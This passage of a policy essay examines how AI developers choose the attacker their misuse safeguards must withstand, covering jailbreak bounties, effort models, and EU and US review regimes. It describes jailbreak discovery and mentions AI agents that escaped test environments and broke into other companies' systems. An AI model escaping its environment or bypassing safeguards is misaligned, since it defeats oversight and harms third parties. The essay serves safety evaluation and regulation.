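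Measurements in expert hours may also become less useful as machines take over the work of finding jailbreaks. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal the company set the same month, to build an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants together. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that it might later face attackers, including state-backed teams, more sophisticated than its existing tests could imitate. In October, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September, the company declared the goal complete by its own assessment.

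### The price of a jailbreak

In May 2025 Anthropic's bug bounty offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality. For 50 hours of work, that is $30 to $520 an hour.

The novice in the safety case from Clymer and colleagues has up to $30,000, so they could in principle offer more for a jailbreak than Anthropic's top reward. Anthropic thinks a private sale is unlikely to help a would-be attacker. The seller would have to find the jailbreak well before anyone else and sell it only to people who wouldn't report it, and the buyer would risk detection. These are real obstacles, but they depend on conditions in the black market rather than on how well the filters work. Anthropic says it watches for such sales and might raise its rewards if jailbreaks sell for more elsewhere.

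The bounty also depends on someone judging how severe each jailbreak is. In a proposal for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic writes that there is still no agreed framework for describing severity. Two companies could therefore report the same number of "serious" jailbreaks but mean different things by "serious".

### An illustration with a mean of 40 hours

An invented example makes it possible to change the attacker and keep everything else the same. Suppose that jailbreaks for a certain safeguard turn up at random, and that an expert needs 40 hours on average to find one. The chance of a break within t hours is then:

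P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/40)

If n experts work independently for t hours each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − exp(−nt/40). Suppose also that the developer accepts a chance of up to 20%.

| Attacker | Chance of a break | Verdict | Mean time needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, 5 hours | 12% | Pass | 22 hours |
| Ten experts, 5 hours each | 71% | Fail | 224 hours |
| One expert, 100 hours | 92% | Fail | 448 hours |

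The safeguard passes against the first attacker and clearly fails against the other two. It would have to be about eleven times as hard to break to pass against the expert with 100 hours. A developer could spend a year making that improvement, or could get a pass by changing one line of its adversary specification to describe a weaker attacker.

The formula is too simple in several ways, and some of its errors are large. It assumes that an expert is as likely to succeed in the first hour as in the fiftieth, which ignores learning and the time needed to get started. Anthropic's public challenge suggests otherwise. If finishing times had followed this pattern with a mean of 50 hours, each finisher would have had about a 52% chance of taking longer than 33 hours, and the chance that all four did so would be about 7%. Four people are too few to prove much, but breaking that system seems to have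 required many hours of work before success became likely. If so, a five-hour attacker has a much lower chance than 12%, and ten of them working separately may achieve very little.

However, real attackers may work together. Ten people who spend five hours each and share what they learn are more like one person working for 50 hours than ten people working separately. Once one of them posts a working jailbreak, everyone else needs almost no time to find one, which is the situation Anthropic worries about most.

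An average of 40 hours also doesn't show how much people differ. Most of those who passed the first question in Anthropic's challenge never finished, so the 50-hour average covers only the few who did. If some people would never succeed, the average for everyone is infinite. Novices also make less progress per hour than experts. Nobody has measured this difference well, but if a novice works at a tenth of an expert's speed, 100 hours count as ten and the chance of a break is 22%, just over the limit.

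Finally, the safeguard changes during the attack. The developer can undo an attacker's progress by repairing a weakness or banning an account, while new techniques can speed that progress up. These corrections would change the percentages a good deal, and some would favour the developer. The percentages would still depend on the attacker, because each correction requires a further assumption about who the attacker is.

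### Two readings of the developer's freedom

One reading is that the freedom to choose the attacker lets developers match safeguards to real threats. Stronger safeguards can also block legitimate requests. After Anthropic retrained its filter on new jailbreaks, the filter wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. A developer that had to stop a state laboratory from getting any useful answer might have to block much of biology. Anthropic could concentrate on a narrow set of dangerous uses, making its filters strong there without affecting most users.

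Different users also pose different risks. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes an October 2026 programme with three tiers of vetted cybersecurity professionals, in which tiers with more checks have fewer safeguards. In an earlier version of the programme, partners found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July. A rule that treated every user as the same determined attacker would have hindered that work. It would also have accounted for the danger that an attacker who steals an approved user's credentials faces fewer safeguards than an ordinary customer does.

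Developers may choose an attacker whom their safeguards can already stop. Anthropic said its 2025 target was to end the easy availability of universal jailbreaks, the problem its filters were best suited to solve. It set aside threats such as short interactions, against which it says its protection is weaker. It keeps the details of its threat models internal to avoid encouraging misuse. This is reasonable, but outsiders can't check whether the excluded attackers are as unlikely as the company believes.

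Evidence of actual misuse partly supports both sides. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* summarises an Anthropic report on activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including activity by spyware vendors and state-sponsored propaganda groups. In one case, someone wanted help with a grant application for work at a military research institute to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Researchers at such an institute have far more expertise than the person with a basic science degree. But Anthropic's systems blocked the request, and the research may have had a legitimate purpose. The company also chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attackers are.

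Anthropic's conduct fits the favourable reading fairly well in some respects. It applied ASL-3 before it had shown that it needed to, and it recommended a tougher attacker for the industry than the one in its own plans. It also published the weaknesses of its own tests, when a company that wanted an easy test could have published far less. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model depends on its developers' safeguards and "how they test them".

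A careful developer and a self-serving one could produce much the same document. Both would consult experts, name a likely attacker, exclude some unlikely ones and report that the safeguards hold. Knowing when each developer chose its attacker would help readers tell them apart, because a developer that commits to an attacker before testing can't fit the attacker to the result. Anthropic set its general standard before its tests, but published its detailed interpretation of that standard in the same report as the results.

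## Who can contest the choice and whether the attacker should be fixed

The imaginary company with the virology model planned for an untrained person with two weeks and judged its safeguards good enough. Several reviewers could examine that judgement, now or in the next few years. They include the European Commission, auditors under new laws in Illinois and California, independent evaluators, and auditors whom companies hire under a voluntary White House accord. Most would check whether the company did what it had promised, but few could tell the company it should have planned for the microbiologist with a skilled friend and six months.

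### The European Commission

The Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of EUR 10 billion could be fined up to EUR 300 million. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that it could also withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

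Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that enforcement starts with Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission require a provider to hand over whatever information is needed to show compliance with Article 55. If that information falls short, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 and require changes.

In such an evaluation, the AI Office could choose its own attacker, for example by giving a microbiologist and a jailbreaker three months with the virology model. The company might reply that such a pair is unlikely, and the Office would still have to argue from the Act's general wording. But the Office would have its own evidence and the power to act on it, which none of the American reviewers has.

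So far, the publicly reported enforcement consists mainly of requests for information. The AI Office sent the first ones in August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as the 29th, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as the 24th. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because he is a lawyer who represents providers. Some requests covered copyright and training data, and others covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Providers of the most capable models also received questions about Article 55.

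Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that all the companies had replied by 9 November. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission was still analysing the answers. The Commission had asked, among other things, how companies use outside experts to test their models. A full answer would probably show what sort of attacker those experts imitated, though Virkkunen's account of the questions doesn't mention attackers.

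On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. These cases involved no misuser, so the answers may reveal little about misuse safeguards. The Commission is still concerned about misuse, however. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes an October warning from Virkkunen that people might use future models to develop biological weapons.

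It isn't entirely clear whether a formal investigation has begun. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating both companies, and adds that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Three weeks later, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen spoke of investigations only as something the Commission could open.

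The AI Office also has new ways to learn about a badly chosen attacker. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models. Suppose the virology company had first written a scenario about the microbiologist and deleted it when the safeguards failed. The Model Report might not show this, but an employee could report it.

### Auditors in Illinois and California

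Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. Like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it adds an annual independent audit. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety.

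Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden says it covers compliance with the whole Act and the developer's internal controls for compliance, while DLA Piper (2026) ties it to the section on safety frameworks. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the auditors as "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds broader. DLA Piper's reading is the safest because it quotes the statute. Akerman compares the law to securities regulation, in which the state requires disclosure and leaves others to judge what a company discloses.

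The auditor judges the virology company against a description of the attacker that the company wrote. If the company commits in its framework to a test against an untrained person with two weeks, the auditor looks for records of that test and, if it finds them, reports that the company complied. If the company commits to a test against the microbiologist but hires amateurs, the auditor reports a breach.

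Wilson Sonsini notes that developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish. The auditor could therefore read a description of the attacker that the developer had redacted from the public version. The audit report also includes recommendations, so the auditor could advise the developer to plan for a stronger attacker, but the public gets only a high-level summary.

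California has taken nearly the opposite approach. Under SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An organisation could therefore test safeguards against an attacker who is a microbiologist with six months, even if the developer's framework described a different one.

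But SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire such an organisation. The virology company could decline to hire one, or it could look for one that assumes a novice attacker. The law bans payment that depends on the result, which removes the most direct incentive to be lenient. An organisation known for assuming highly capable attackers might still struggle to find clients.

Fear of lawsuits could push developers the other way. Under SB 813, an audit to an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a case about harm from an AI model. A company that expects to be sued may want to show that its safeguards were tested against a credible attacker. The agency must also convene working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing companies to help identify standards, and these groups could propose a common attacker.

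According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have set up a commission to write standards for auditors, some on compliance with existing law and some on best practice in safety. This was a more direct route, because the commission could have used the safety standards to set a minimum attacker that safeguards must resist.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029 they must register before they sell or carry out the audits it covers, and they must avoid conflicts of interest. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state can remove an auditor for violations and refer the case to the Attorney General. An auditor could lose its registration for hiding a financial interest in the virology company, but probably not for honestly accepting a weak attacker.

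### Independent evaluators and the White House accord

Independent evaluators can't fine developers, but their findings have already led to changes in safeguards. OpenAI updated its protections after the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The Institute had not limited its testing to attackers OpenAI considered likely. However, OpenAI was free to ignore the result, and another developer might have done so.

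Unlike a tester with an account, evaluators embedded in a laboratory could read internal threat models and see which attackers the company had considered and dropped. They could also see whether it changed its description of the attacker after a bad test result. Their agreement with the laboratory determines how much of this they may examine or publish. If their job is only to confirm that staff follow the company's procedures, they are in much the same position as the Illinois auditor, although they can see more.

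The wording of the White House accord has the same limitation. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies agree to have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest.

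The outside reviewer is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A filter that the virology company built to stop amateurs meets that standard if it stops amateurs. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or test method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could adopt a shared description of the attacker, but they would then be writing the test for their own products.

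The US government could also supply its own attacker. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that set up a review of frontier models before release. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expected a hard test could stay out. A new interagency Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, also has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due by early February 2027.

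### What a minimum attacker would add

Nearly all of these reviewers would have an easier job if a standard set a minimum level of attacker that misuse safeguards must resist, as the EU Code does for the theft of model weights. Nuclear regulators have long done this with the design basis threat, a description of the attackers a plant's security must be able to defeat.

An Illinois auditor would then have a benchmark that the company didn't write. The Computer & Communications Industry Association has objected that the means to carry out the Illinois audits don't exist yet. Tech Jacks Solutions, which reports the objection, mentions the lack of a standard method and agreed standards of evidence. Defining a minimum attacker would fill only part of this gap, but two auditors who used the same definition could at least compare their findings.

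A minimum would also limit how far companies could compete by assuming a weaker attacker. Planning for a stronger one costs more and usually means blocking more legitimate questions. Customers notice the blocked questions but not the failed attacks. Virkkunen has warned that competitive pressure could lead companies to release products they haven't tested enough, according to cash.ch. A minimum that applied to every company would remove some of that pressure. But a company that now plans for a stronger attacker might see no reason to continue, especially if meeting the minimum brought a presumption of conformity.

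CSET points out that the EU Code makes providers define the risk they accept in advance, so they can't loosen the limit just before a release. This protection is weaker if providers can still change the attacker they assume. A provider that accepts a 1% chance of a successful attack can keep that figure but make it easier to meet by assuming the attacker is a novice instead of a microbiologist.

### Objections to fixing the attacker

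Attackers change quickly, so a description that seems demanding this year may be far too mild in two years. A sensible minimum would therefore specify the attacker's resources, such as time and budget, without restricting their methods. An attacker with 80 hours and $30,000 could use any tools that money buys on the day of the test. If new software finds jailbreaks twice as fast, the attacker can do in 80 hours what used to take 160, and the safeguard has to improve to keep passing. This works only if the rules let testers use current tools. The figures would also need revising if a different sort of person started to attempt attacks.

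Developers also tend to tune their products to a fixed test, as they can with China's question banks. This is less of a problem with a fixed attacker, because testers can keep their requests secret and change tactics when something fails. A developer that makes its model very hard for a biologist with six months to exploit has done what the rule was meant to achieve. Companies may still aim to pass only narrowly. If safeguards must last 80 hours, for example, a company may stop improving them once they last 90. Reporting how long the safeguards lasted, as well as whether they passed, would show this.

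A single minimum attacker would fit some harms and products badly. In their comments to NIST on its misuse guidance, Chan, Anderljung and three co-authors asked for developers of open models to be treated differently. They also wanted the definition of a dangerous model to stay somewhat ambiguous, because it is uncertain which models pose serious risks. They weren't discussing minimum attackers, but both points apply here too. Setting a separate minimum for each type of harm would solve much of the problem, since a regulator could start with biology and leave the rest undecided.

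Open weights are harder to accommodate because even a weak attacker would usually succeed with a model they had downloaded. Requiring safeguards to resist a minimum attacker with access to the weights would amount to a ban on releasing them, unless the developer had kept the dangerous knowledge out of the model. That may be the right policy for some models, but legislators should adopt it openly rather than through a line about attacker access in a technical standard.

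A published threshold might also help attackers, and Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models internal partly for this reason. But an attacker would learn little from a figure such as two weeks and $30,000, which suggests that a third week of work might succeed but not what to do in that week. The EU has published the budget and team size of the attacker it describes as trying to steal model weights. The harmful requests used in a test are much more sensitive because they can reveal steps toward making a weapon, and a regulator could keep them secret while publishing the attacker's skill, time and money.

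None of these replies establishes what the figures should be. There have been so few chemical and biological attacks that a committee choosing six months over two weeks would partly be guessing. But developers already guess, each separately and with a commercial interest in the answer. If a regulator published its guess, critics would at least have a specific figure to dispute.

### Four designs in between

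A government can choose a design between full discretion and one attacker for every purpose. The table applies four such designs to the virology company. The company's safeguards withstood experts for 150 hours. The company planned for an untrained person with about 80 working hours, but the microbiologist's friend would have about 1,040.

| Design | Result for the company | What remains a judgement |
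|---|---|---|
| Required disclosure template | Publishes its two-week novice and passes | Whether the novice is a credible choice |
| Minimum attacker for biology, set at the microbiologist and the friend | Almost certainly fails | What counts as a break, and whether to plan for anyone stronger |
| Confidential attacker set by a government | Learns whether it passed, and perhaps little more | Whether officials chose well, which outsiders can't check |
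| Effort bands, updated yearly | Lands in a band for 100 to 1,000 expert hours | Which band such a model needs |

A disclosure template would be the easiest to introduce. Each developer would fill in the same entries for each kind of harm, such as "ordinary account, basic biology training, can use published jailbreaks, $30,000, 60 days, fails if the attacker gets 30 useful answers." CSET criticises the EU Code because companies publish so little under it, and a few lines like these would help without exposing much. The form should also include the date the developer chose this attacker and the attacker it assumed when it judged how dangerous the model was, so that readers could see whether the two attackers match. The template would not prevent a company from choosing a novice as its attacker, even if the company filled in every line honestly.

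A minimum for each type of harm would prevent that. It wouldn't need to cover every risk on the EU Code's list, because a model may escape its developer's control without anyone misusing it. The minimum should apply only to models that could do serious harm without safeguards, or it would burden developers whose models give attackers no real help. It would also need to define what counts as a successful attack. Otherwise, the virology company could count only a complete set of 30 answers as a break and report that the microbiologist, who obtained 25, had failed.

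If officials kept their description of the attacker confidential, they could base it on intelligence that no developer has. The AI Office could use such a description in its own evaluations, and US officials could use one in the voluntary review before release. But developers can't plan for an attacker they don't know about, and if they are told, they can tune their safeguards to it. Secrecy would also make it hard to tell whether lobbying had led officials to choose a weaker attacker, and two governments might choose different attackers for the same model. These problems would matter less if the confidential description were added to a public minimum.

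Effort bands would separate the measurement from the policy decision. Testers would report roughly how many expert hours a safeguard withstands, and a regulator would decide how many are enough for a given model. Proving that a safeguard belongs in a high band takes a lot of work. If jailbreaks turn up at random and take m hours on average, the chance of finding none in T hours is exp(−T/m). To be 95% confident that the average is at least m, testers need to work without success for:

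T = m × ln 20 ≈ 3m

A band that starts at 1,000 hours would therefore require about 3,000 hours of failed attempts. At an assumed $150 an hour, that would cost $450,000. A leading developer could easily afford this, but a small one might not be able to.

Testers in Anthropic's invited programme spent slightly more than 3,000 hours in total without finding a jailbreak that met its criteria, so the programme would just qualify under this formula. But 183 of the 405 invited testers shared those hours, and most of them probably worked for less time than the fastest finisher of the company's later public challenge. The rules for the bands would have to set how long each tester works as well as the total, and how to convert expert hours to novice hours.

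Yearly updates would keep up with gradual improvements in tools, but a published jailbreak can suddenly cut the effort of bypassing a safeguard from hundreds of hours to a few minutes. The safeguard would keep its old rating until the next update unless the rules suspended it as soon as the jailbreak appeared.
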